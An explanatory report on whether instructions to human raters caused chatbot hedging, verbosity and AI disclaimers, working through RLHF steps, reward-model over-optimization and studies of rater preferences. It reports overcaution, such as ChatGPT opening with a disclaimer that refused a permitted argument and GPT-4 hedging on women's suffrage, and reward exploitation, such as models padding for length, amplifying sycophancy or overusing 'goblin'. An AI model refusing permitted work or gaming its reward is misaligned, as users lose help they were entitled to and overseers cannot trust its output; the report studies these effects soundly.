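# Did Rater Instructions Cause Chatbot Hedging, Long Answers and AI Disclaimers?

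## How can instructions to raters end up in a chatbot's style?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn much of their style from people the developer pays to write sample answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Papers call these people labelers, annotators, reviewers or AI trainers; this report calls them all raters. Rater instructions are the developer's written guidance to them on what counts as a good answer. When a chatbot picks up a habit that users dislike, the developer may have asked for it, or for something close to it, in those instructions.

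This report covers three chatbot habits, illustrated here with invented examples. Hedging means qualifying an answer, and over-hedging means qualifying it more than the evidence warrants. A chatbot over-hedges if a user asks whether ice floats on water and it replies that ice generally tends to float, although this may depend on conditions. Verbosity means writing more than the question needs, such as answering a request for the capital of Peru with "Lima" and then three paragraphs on the city's founding and climate. A chatbot gives an AI disclaimer if a user asks for a kitten's name and it begins by saying that, as an AI language model, it has no personal preferences.

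In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) suspected that instructions to raters had contributed to hedging in InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it attributed the chatbot's long answers partly to trainers' preferences. Neither remark explains how a guideline affects the output of a model that was never shown it. The guideline's influence passes through several training steps, and at each one something other than the instructions can produce the same habit.

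### The training steps

Before rater instructions play any part, training starts with a base model, which only predicts text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the model learning to complete billions of sentences from the internet, such as "instead of turning left, she turned ___". A base model can produce hedged or rambling text because people write such text, but it has no settled way of answering questions.

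Next, raters write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the demonstration data covered about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model to reproduce such answers. This is the most direct way for an instruction to affect a chatbot's style. If the guidance tells raters to admit uncertainty, they write answers that admit it, and the model learns both to admit uncertainty and to use the raters' wording. Fine-tuning also roughly reproduces frequencies. If a tenth of the demonstrations for some kind of question open with a disclaimer, the fine-tuned model should open with one about a tenth of the time. For ChatGPT, however, OpenAI had trainers write both sides of a conversation and gave them model-written suggestions to work from, so some phrases in the data could have come from an earlier model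 rather than a rater.

Raters then compare answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs with a better and a worse answer. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the researchers' written instructions guided both the demonstrations and the comparisons. These instructions changed during the project, and they set priorities as well as describing good answers. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations. A published guideline is therefore evidence about the stage it was written for, and not necessarily about the training data.

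Raters also received guidance beyond the written instructions. InstructGPT's researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI described weekly meetings with ChatGPT's reviewers. Some of OpenAI's guidance was specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some was broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). Raters must decide for themselves how to apply broad guidance. Two raters could both follow the second rule, one by preferring a short neutral answer and the other by preferring four paragraphs that weigh opposing views.

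The comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer raters would prefer. The training data include the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. A rater may have picked the hedged answer because she was following the guidelines, because she likes cautious people, or because she was tired and it looked thorough, and the record is the same in all three cases. This missing information is much of the reason claims about rater instructions are hard to test.

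The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step, the comparisons and the reward model together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so any effect the rater instructions had at this step came through the reward model's scores.

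Other companies used similar methods. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that it had gathered over a million comparisons from people applying its guidelines. Training has since become more complicated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. In an update that OpenAI withdrew, one of these signals came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks by users, who had read no rater instructions. In another variant, a language model compares the answers by applying written principles, so the instructions are part of the input to the model that produces the labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of a wider family of methods for training on preferences. The older sequence is the relevant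 one for the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, whose habits started the argument.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A guideline or a rater's taste will usually change the outcome of only some comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two formulas needed to see how a small bias in the ratings can become a conspicuous habit in the chatbot.

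The first is the Bradley–Terry model, which connects scores to choices. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Turned around, the formula gives that difference as the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

A reward model is trained to assign scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Other things being equal, if raters choose responses with a certain feature exactly half the time, that feature adds nothing to the score, and if they choose them slightly more often, it adds a little.

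The second formula describes the chatbot after reinforcement learning. Developers do not simply maximize reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The model that makes the best trade between reward and penalty gives each answer y the probability

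P(trained)(y) = P(start)(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words: take the starting probability, multiply it by exp(reward / β), and renormalize. Beta is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and a small β lets differences in reward dominate. Because β divides the reward inside an exponential, modest changes in it have large effects.

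Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Raters see pairs of answers that are equally good except that one is hedged and the other plain, and they pick the hedged one 55% of the time. Its reward advantage is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20. Before reinforcement learning the model hedges on 20% of questions, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/β). At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 7.4, the odds become 1.86, and the model hedges about 65% of the time. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is about 55 and the model hedges about 93% of the time. The same arithmetic for other tilts:

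| Share of pairs in which raters pick the hedged answer | Hedging after training, β = 0.1 | Hedging after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | under 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 94% | over 99% |

Hedging doesn't change if there is no tilt, whatever the value of β. But a tilt of two percentage points, which a developer could easily miss in a sample of ratings, nearly doubles hedging at the weaker of the two settings.

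The final rate of hedging also depends on how often the fine-tuned model hedged to begin with, which instructions can affect through the demonstrations. If that model had hedged on 10% of questions instead of 20%, the same 55% preference for hedging at β = 0.1 would have raised the rate to 45% instead of 65%. One guideline can therefore affect both the demonstrations raters write and the answers they choose.

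*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general version of this result. The paper is about a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any behavior that an answer either shows or lacks. The change in how often the behavior appears is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting frequency. If the starting model never produces the behavior, p is zero and the behavior cannot increase. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore make an occasional disclaimer constant, but only if some earlier stage has already introduced it.

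The illustration rests on strong assumptions:

- Answers come in two kinds, and all answers of one kind have the same reward. In practice rewards vary within each kind, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can decide the direction of the change when the penalty is weak.
- The reward model has learned the raters' tilt exactly.
- The tilt is the same for every question.
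- Training runs all the way to the optimum that the formula describes.

Real training violates all four assumptions, and InstructGPT gives some idea of how much this matters. At its β of 0.02, the formula predicts that a 55% tilt would lead to hedging on more than 99.9% of questions, but Ouyang and colleagues say their model sometimes hedged. The gap probably reflects some mixture of an average tilt far smaller than 55%, plain answers winning on many kinds of question, and training stopping well short of the optimum. The formula is useful for showing the direction of an effect and how sensitive it is, but it predicts any particular model's behavior poorly.

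Experimental evidence on sycophancy, though not on hedging, supports the idea that optimization moves a chatbot toward the kind of answer that reward models score higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers per question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. If hedging behaves the same way, an average over all questions could hide a large rise on some and a fall on others.

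### When training goes past what the ratings support

In the worked example, the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, and by their pairwise standard the model that hedges 93% of the time is an improvement. If anything went wrong, it was that training turned a mild preference between two answers into a habit of hedging nearly every answer.

Over-optimization, a different failure, means training so hard against a reward model that the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. It happens because the reward model only approximates the raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller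 "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized chatbots against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted to the data. That curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimization lowers the gold score. The curve for reinforcement learning was similar but included a logarithm. More comparison data and larger reward models both improved the outcome, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the chatbot moved from the starting model but did not raise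 the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the data. They call a fixed limit on divergence the consensus recipe against over-optimization, and conclude that the limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many ratings raises the limit by a fixed amount. Methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. It also found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, extrapolate more strongly from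 simple features such as length.

That last result suggests how over-optimization could produce a habit that no rater wanted. If raters like complete answers, which tend to be longer, a reward model may come to score length itself. Training a chatbot hard to maximize that score would then produce padding that raters would mark down if they saw it. Gao and colleagues did not test this, since they measured overall quality as judged by a model and did not track particular habits.

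### Four possible causes

An over-hedged or overlong answer can therefore have at least four sources, which call for different remedies. If a developer rewrites only the instructions and keeps the same raters, prompts, rating screen and training settings, the effect should depend on the source.

One explanation is that raters choose hedged answers because the written instructions tell them to, or because they read the instructions that way. This explanation fits best where the developer treats raters as stand-ins for its own staff. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this the "extension" model, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and classifies InstructGPT under it. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. If the instructions are the cause, rewriting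 them should change the raters' choices first and then the chatbot's style, in the same direction. If the raters' choices don't change, the explanation can be rejected without training a model.

**The raters' own taste** may explain the style if people simply like answers that sound careful or look thorough. Taste matters most where the guidance is thin, and Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with early work at Anthropic, another AI developer, which mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. If taste is the cause, deleting a sentence about humility from the guideline should change little, because raters would have chosen the same answers without it. Screening makes the effects of taste and instructions somewhat harder to separate, because a developer who hires people for agreeing with its researchers gets raters whose taste already resembles the guideline.

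**The way ratings are collected can create or enlarge a tilt.** It matters what raters see, how many answers they must rank, whether they may declare a tie and how ties are handled. On InstructGPT's rating screen, OpenAI encouraged raters to tie answers of similar quality, but it dropped the ties before training the reward model. To limit cost, it had only one person label most comparisons. In the invented example, suppose raters call 80% of the pairs a tie and pick the hedged answer in 55% of the rest. If the ties are dropped, the reward model learns the full advantage of 0.20, and hedging goes to 65% at β = 0.1. If each tie instead counts as half a win for each answer, the same opinions give the hedged answer a 51% share, and hedging goes to 27%.

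There is direct evidence that the way preferences are collected affects the results, though not for these habits specifically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and rater training shifted the preferences people expressed in sequential decision tasks, even with the underlying reward held fixed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many ratings express no settled preference because people make up an answer on the spot from cues in the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, raters' tastes are harder to separate from the effects of the collection method than this list suggests. A bias that comes from the method should persist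 when the guidelines are rewritten, but change with a new interface or a new rule about ties.

Reinforcement learning amplifies any bias the reward model has learned and can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of words like "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, that reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also rose in samples generated without the Nerdy prompt. Model-written answers containing the words then got into later fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. An instruction was part of the cause, since the personality's prompt called for playful language, but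 it did not specifically call for goblins.

The effect of rewriting a guideline depends on where the tilt toward hedging came from. If it came from the raters, amplification means that even a slight change in their choices should produce a larger change in the chatbot. In the invented model, if raters went from choosing the hedged answer 55% of the time back to 50%, the hedging rate would fall from 93% to 20%. If the tilt came from an error in the reward model, new instructions may have no effect. If the developer keeps training on answers from older models, the habit can continue after the guideline that started it has changed.

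These causes can act together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose raters' taste alone would lead them to choose hedged answers 52% of the time, and the instructions raise that to 55%. At β = 0.1, taste alone would raise the chatbot's hedging from 20% of answers to 36%, the instructions alone would raise it to about 46%, and the two together would raise it to 65%. The contributions add up as differences in reward but not as percentages of hedged answers, so even in a toy model where every number is known, there is no single answer to how much of the hedging came from the instructions.

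A developer unhappy with hedging will usually add an instruction against it. If that instruction is clear enough, raters can follow it over their own taste, so hedging would fall whether or not the old instructions had caused it. Deleting the original instruction without replacing it is a more informative test, but a company trying to fix a product has little reason to run it.

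## Did instructions to reward humility make early chatbots hedge?

The InstructGPT paper is unusually direct in suggesting that a developer's own instructions may have made its model hedge. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT, given a simple question, sometimes replied that there was no one answer and listed several, even when one was fairly clear from the context. They suspected that this happened "partly because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", which means admitting the limits of what one knows. Raters might therefore have favored hedged answers, and the reward model might have learned to score them higher.

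The researchers who wrote that sentence also wrote the instructions, so there is little reason to doubt that OpenAI asked raters to reward humility in some form. It is much less certain that this caused the hedging. The researchers only "suspect" that it "partly" explains the habit, and they say that raters "may" have rewarded hedged answers. The paper doesn't count hedged answers or compare these raters with others who had different instructions.

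### The cannonball and the pumpkin

The paper's example of over-hedging is InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. The answer said that nobody could predict the outcome accurately because there were too many factors. It listed the ball's size, weight, density, velocity and force, the pumpkin's material, and the distance between the two at the moment of impact. It then gave some likely outcomes: knocking the pumpkin to the ground, cracking it, or "completely obliterating it".

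InstructGPT gave the right answer, but only at the end of 97 words. Before that, it used the phrases of a humble answer, but much of the uncertainty it expressed was spurious. The question already said that the ball was fast and well aimed, and the distance between two objects at the moment of impact is zero. A humble person might instead admit to not knowing how far the pieces would fly.

This makes the role of the instruction less obvious. Raters who sensibly followed an instruction to reward humility would mark this answer down, since they know roughly what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. The instruction could still be responsible if raters treated cautious wording as humility and rewarded it even on easy questions. Or raters may have rewarded caution only on hard questions, as OpenAI wanted, and the reward model wrongly generalized that preference to easy ones.

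Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that make the model fail and add them to the training data, could dramatically reduce over-hedging. They did not propose changing the instruction. Their remedy suits a reward model that has generalized badly, but it would probably also work if the instruction was to blame, because enough examples of plain answers ranked above hedged ones would reduce hedging whatever its cause.

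Another of the paper's examples suggests a different explanation. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT began by saying that there was no clear answer but many theories, and ended by leaving the matter to each individual. The researchers present this as a different mistake, accepting a false premise, and attribute it to a shortage of such prompts in the training data. But the sock answer hedges at least as much as the pumpkin answer. If a shortage of examples can explain the sock answer, it might also explain the pumpkin answer. Perhaps the comparisons included too few easy questions on which a plain answer beat a hedged one, a possibility the paper doesn't rule out.

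The researchers chose both prompts to illustrate failures, although they did not select among the model's answers to them. The examples show that InstructGPT over-hedged, but not how often.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI could have tested part of this explanation with models it already had. If hedging came from the reward model, InstructGPT should have hedged more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. OpenAI had trained both versions in three sizes, and raters had judged their answers to the same kinds of prompt. Counting the hedged answers from each version would have shown which training step increased hedging, though not whether the instructions were the cause.

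Most demonstrations were too short to contain a list of caveats like the one about the pumpkin, which makes them a less likely source of it. Three quarters of the demonstrations for prompts that raters wrote were at most 41 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and three quarters of those for customers' prompts were at most 88. This is weak evidence, because the lengths cover every kind of task, including ones that need only a word or two.

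OpenAI's rating form also had no item that would have yielded a count of evasive answers. Besides a score for overall quality, it had eleven yes-or-no items, such as whether an answer made things up, gave harmful advice, or expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. The form might even have encouraged hedging, because raters filled in items like these for each answer before they ranked the set, and a model can avoid most of the faults on the list by not committing itself to anything. If this affected the rankings, some of the hedging came from how OpenAI collected ratings and not from what it told raters to value. Ouyang and colleagues did not test that possibility either.

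Their nearest measurement used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. One version of the test included a prompt telling the model to reply "I have no comment" when it was unsure. In that version, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3, the model it was built from, was worse at avoiding confident falsehoods. InstructGPT was more cautious, but the prompt called for caution and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions. Without that prompt, most of the InstructGPT models still gave more answers that were both truthful and informative than GPT-3 did, which would not have happened if they had simply dodged questions.

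OpenAI did test the effect of changing the raters. A second group, which had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. OpenAI also split the original raters into five groups and trained each reward model on data from four of them. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of raters in the fifth 69.6% of the time.

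It therefore made little difference who the raters were. Shared instructions could explain that result, but a taste that most raters had in common could explain it equally well. To separate the two, OpenAI would have had to keep the same raters and change their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that researchers needed to study how different instructions affect the data and, through it, the model.

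### The published instructions

The excerpt that the paper reprints from the rater instructions contains no line about humility. The only expression of uncertainty it discusses is an example of a bad answer. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the premise instead of replying "It's not totally clear".

The rest of the excerpt also counts against the pumpkin answer. Raters were to reward clear language and answers to the question the user meant to ask, and to mark down rambling. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but raters were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Suppose a rater compared the pumpkin answer with one that read "It would almost certainly burst." The short answer is more helpful, at least as accurate, and not about anything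 high-stakes, so a rater following these rules should prefer it.

Some raters might still have found reasons in the excerpt to prefer cautious answers. A rater who could not check a claim might have applied the line against "information with questionable authenticity" to any confident statement. Raters were also told to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and some people prefer a careful one. But these would be a rater's own interpretations, not the instruction that the researchers described.

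The excerpt does not contradict the researchers, because OpenAI wrote it for the final evaluations, after training the model. An earlier version may have had a line about humility, or researchers may have given the advice in the shared chat room.

The order of priorities makes this explanation a little less plausible, however. Humility seems to belong under truthfulness, which ranked below helpfulness during training, so an instruction to reward it should have mattered mostly when two answers were about equally helpful. The instruction could have produced answers like the one about the pumpkin only if raters saw hedging as helpful or gave humility more weight than the stated priorities implied.

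The paper also links to a fuller set of instructions. In the project's code repository, *InstructGPT* (2022), OpenAI describes these also as guidance for the final evaluations. Any advice in them about uncertainty would therefore not show what raters read while producing the training data.

Later documents based on OpenAI's guidance do not supply the missing information. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) adapted parts of the public InstructGPT guidelines for another project. He asked raters to choose whichever answer they personally found more useful and did not mention uncertainty, but his instructions are so short that the omission means little. OpenAI (2024) also drew on its earlier rater documentation for the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, but published it two years after InstructGPT.

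### How hedging could win without a rule about humility

Raters could have favored hedged answers simply because they were trying to reward true ones. GPT-3's answer to the pumpkin question, also printed in the paper, was that the ball would bounce off and that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Any rater who cares about accuracy would prefer the long list of caveats. Such errors were common. On tasks where the answer should have come only from text in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Most comparisons involved answers from supervised models, not GPT-3 itself, but raters probably still saw plenty of confident falsehoods.

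An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose raters dislike unnecessary hedging. When a plain answer is true, they choose the hedged alternative only 40% of the time. When the plain answer is false, they choose the hedged one 90% of the time. If f is the share of plain answers that are false, the hedged answer wins with probability

0.4 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f = 0.4 + 0.5f

The last column below uses the reinforcement learning formula from the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1 and a model that initially hedges on 20% of questions.

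| Plain answers that are false | Comparisons the hedged answer wins | Hedging after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | under 1% |
| 10% | 45% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% |
| 40% | 60% | 94% |

If 30% of the plain answers are false, training more than triples the rate of hedging, even though these raters prefer a plain answer whenever it is right. Raters who prefer true answers can cause this increase without any instruction about humility.

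The calculation assumes that the reward model cannot tell true plain answers from false ones. A better reward model would reward hedging only on questions where plain answers are likely to be wrong, which is what a developer would want. A real one will fall somewhere in between, and if it had learned the difference badly, it would make mistakes such as rewarding hedging on easy questions.

If false plain answers caused the hedging, it should fall as the models whose answers raters compare become more accurate, even if the instructions stay the same. If the instruction caused it, as the researchers' own explanation holds, better models would reduce hedging less and removing the instruction would reduce it more. Both causes could easily have contributed in InstructGPT. The 40% figure also depends on how raters judge hedging when the plain answer is right, which experiments on people's judgments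 of expressed uncertainty can measure directly.

### The guidelines on controversial topics

In February 2023, after complaints about political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI released part of its guidelines for raters. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023) describes a three-page document dated July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's launch. Kopytoff (2023) reports in *‘I can’t answer that’* that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022 to reflect what it had learned from the launch. A catalogue entry, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, describes them as used in fine-tuning. That makes them more relevant to the model's habits than the InstructGPT excerpt, which was for evaluation.

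The passages most likely to encourage hedging deal with "culture war" topics such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. According to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, the model was supposed to offer to describe the views of various people and movements and, where possible, break politically loaded questions into simpler factual ones. Raters who followed this advice would prefer answers that set out several opinions without choosing one.

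Some users will find such answers evasive, but they are not necessarily over-hedged, because evidence does not settle whether abortion is wrong the way it settles what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. The guidelines could have caused over-hedging only if the model carried the same style over to questions with clear answers. That could well have happened, since OpenAI said its guidelines outlined a few categories and that models generalized from raters' feedback to everything else users asked.

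For Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers asked ChatGPT whether Joe Biden was a good president and, separately, whether Donald Trump had been one. Both answers began by professing neutrality, but the one about Biden then mentioned some of his accomplishments, while the one about Trump mentioned none. OpenAI's guidelines told raters not to favor any political group, so they explain the neutral openings better than the difference that followed.

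In a blogger's test, ChatGPT's reply went more clearly against the guidelines. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the model should provide it "without qualifiers". In *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, Boucher (2023) asked ChatGPT for such an argument, and the reply opened with a disclaimer that taking a position was not within its programming.

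The model may have learned the general advice against taking positions and applied it to a request that the guidelines specifically exempted. If so, the instructions caused the disclaimer, even though OpenAI had asked for the opposite in this case. The disclaimer may instead have come from other training data. A single reply is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and raters had worked under more than one version of the guidelines.

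In the post that accompanied the guidelines, OpenAI promised raters clearer instructions about bias and about controversial figures and themes, so it evidently believed that better instructions would change ChatGPT's answers. But it did not report how often ChatGPT hedged, or compare its answers before and after a change in the guidelines. The release documents an instruction that could plausibly lead to hedging, and the evidence that it did comes from a handful of prompts run by people outside OpenAI.

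### Hedging in GPT-4

In the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the risks of the model it launched in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that "inappropriate hedging behaviors" could worsen stereotyping or demeaning harms. It added that some versions of GPT-4 tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Giving several views on that question is harmful in itself, because it treats women's right to vote as open to debate.

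A model might give this kind of answer if it applied the advice about controversial topics too broadly, but OpenAI did not name a cause. It also did not say which versions hedged or how often.

OpenAI also linked hedging to overreliance, which means trusting a model so much that one misses its mistakes. OpenAI said that GPT-4 still tended to hedge and that some of its early studies suggested "this epistemic humility may inadvertently foster overreliance". The worry was that users would trust the model because it seemed cautious. Someone who has seen GPT-4 admit doubt a few times may assume that it always does so when it is unsure, and stop checking its confident answers, even though GPT-4 also made things up without warning. OpenAI added that users might pay less attention to the hedges over time.

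OpenAI used the phrase "epistemic humility" in 2022 for what it wanted raters to reward and in 2023 for how GPT-4 behaved, so the shared wording does not support the earlier claim about InstructGPT. The studies OpenAI mentions in the passage examine how hedging affects users, not whether an instruction to raters caused it.

The system card also prints answers from two versions of GPT-4 to the same prompts. OpenAI had fine-tuned the early version to follow instructions, and the launch version to be more helpful and harmless. One prompt asked for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race. The early version called this "a bit of a tricky question" because attractiveness is so subjective. The launch version warned that the topic was highly subjective and potentially controversial, then explained how to write the program. So the later safety training was not the only source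 of GPT-4's hedging. The comparison doesn't show much more than that, because OpenAI picked the examples to illustrate particular risks and changed far more than the rater instructions between the two versions.

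## Do raters prefer hedged answers when nobody asks them to?

Raters mostly don't prefer hedged answers, if hedging means saying "I'm not sure". Several studies since InstructGPT have found that people rate answers lower when they admit doubt, although the difference is sometimes tiny. This makes it more plausible that InstructGPT hedged because raters were told to reward humility, as OpenAI suggested. That instruction may have added little if raters already liked hedged answers, but if they disliked them, something other than their taste pushed the model toward hedging, and the instruction is an obvious candidate.

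The inference is weaker than it looks, because researchers have mostly measured how raters react to admissions of doubt. People also use "hedging" for vague answers and for answers that list many viewpoints. Raters might give a lower rating to an answer that admits doubt and still reward one that lists many considerations.

### Ratings of cautious and assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came close to testing raters' own taste. They asked five chatbots for how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions. In prompts hidden from raters, they told the chatbots to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" in some cases and "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in others. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, looked for errors, and rated their assertiveness. The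 researchers told the people scoring quality to use whatever criteria they thought important, and gave them no guidance on uncertainty.

Answers written with a prompt to be cautious got the lowest quality scores, and those written with a prompt to be assertive scored slightly higher than answers written without either prompt. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation alone doesn't show that raters were rewarding assertiveness, since good answers may sound more assertive.

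The cautious answers were also worse in ways that have little to do with humility. The cautious prompt raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and in another of the paper's experiments, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other fault. One chatbot, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. Most raters would mark this down for not answering the question. People therefore probably dislike hedging itself less than the low scores suggest. A cleaner experiment would compare two answers that are identical except that one adds "I think".

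The error counts are more striking. The researchers checked a sample of answers themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers':

| Prompt given to the chatbot | Factually wrong according to crowdworkers | Factually wrong according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Neither | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious answers contained the fewest errors, which Hosking and colleagues attribute to those answers being shorter and making fewer claims. But the crowdworkers reported the most errors in them, even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers seem to have judged accuracy partly by tone.

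This is a problem for one alternative to OpenAI's explanation, namely that hedged answers won because the plain ones were so often false. Raters can only punish a false answer if they notice that it is false. With neither prompt, the crowdworkers marked about a fifth as many answers wrong as the researchers did. Suppose the raters in the earlier invented example, who chose the hedged answer 40% of the time against a true plain answer and 90% against a false one, likewise notice only a fifth of the false ones and treat the rest as true. If 30% of plain answers are false, the hedged answer wins

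0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 43%

of comparisons instead of 55%. At β = 0.1, training then cuts hedging from 20% of answers to between 1% and 2%, where the original example had it rising to 65%. These raters would have to catch two thirds of the false answers just to keep hedging where it started.

OpenAI's raters may well have caught that many, because OpenAI had screened them and the claim that a pumpkin is a magnet is easier to recognize as false than a wrong detail in a fluent how-to guide. So the alternative explanation is still possible for InstructGPT, but it should have become less likely as models' mistakes became harder to spot.

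Hosking and colleagues also found that a checklist can affect ratings. The crowdworkers who checked each answer for errors then gave it an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores were more closely related to that error than the scores of people who had not seen the list. The yes-or-no items on OpenAI's form could have influenced InstructGPT's raters too. Hosking and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that such items make raters favor hedges, and a list that counts refusals as errors would probably make raters disfavor them.

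### Hedges in existing preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public datasets in which raters had already chosen between texts. They looked for phrases that weaken a claim, such as "maybe", and phrases that strengthen it, such as "I'm certain". Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

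Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favor strengthening phrases, but these too were slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Plain statements did best, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

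The bias is small, but reinforcement learning could amplify it. Hedged texts won about 47.6% of their comparisons with plain ones if the 9% is a ratio, or 45.5% if it is a difference in percentage points. In the earlier worked example with β = 0.1, a bias of either size would reduce hedging from 20% of answers, to about 9% or 4% respectively. To get raters to choose hedged answers 55% of the time instead of 45.5%, an instruction to reward humility would have to raise the reward for hedging by 0.38, nearly twice as much as if raters had been indifferent.

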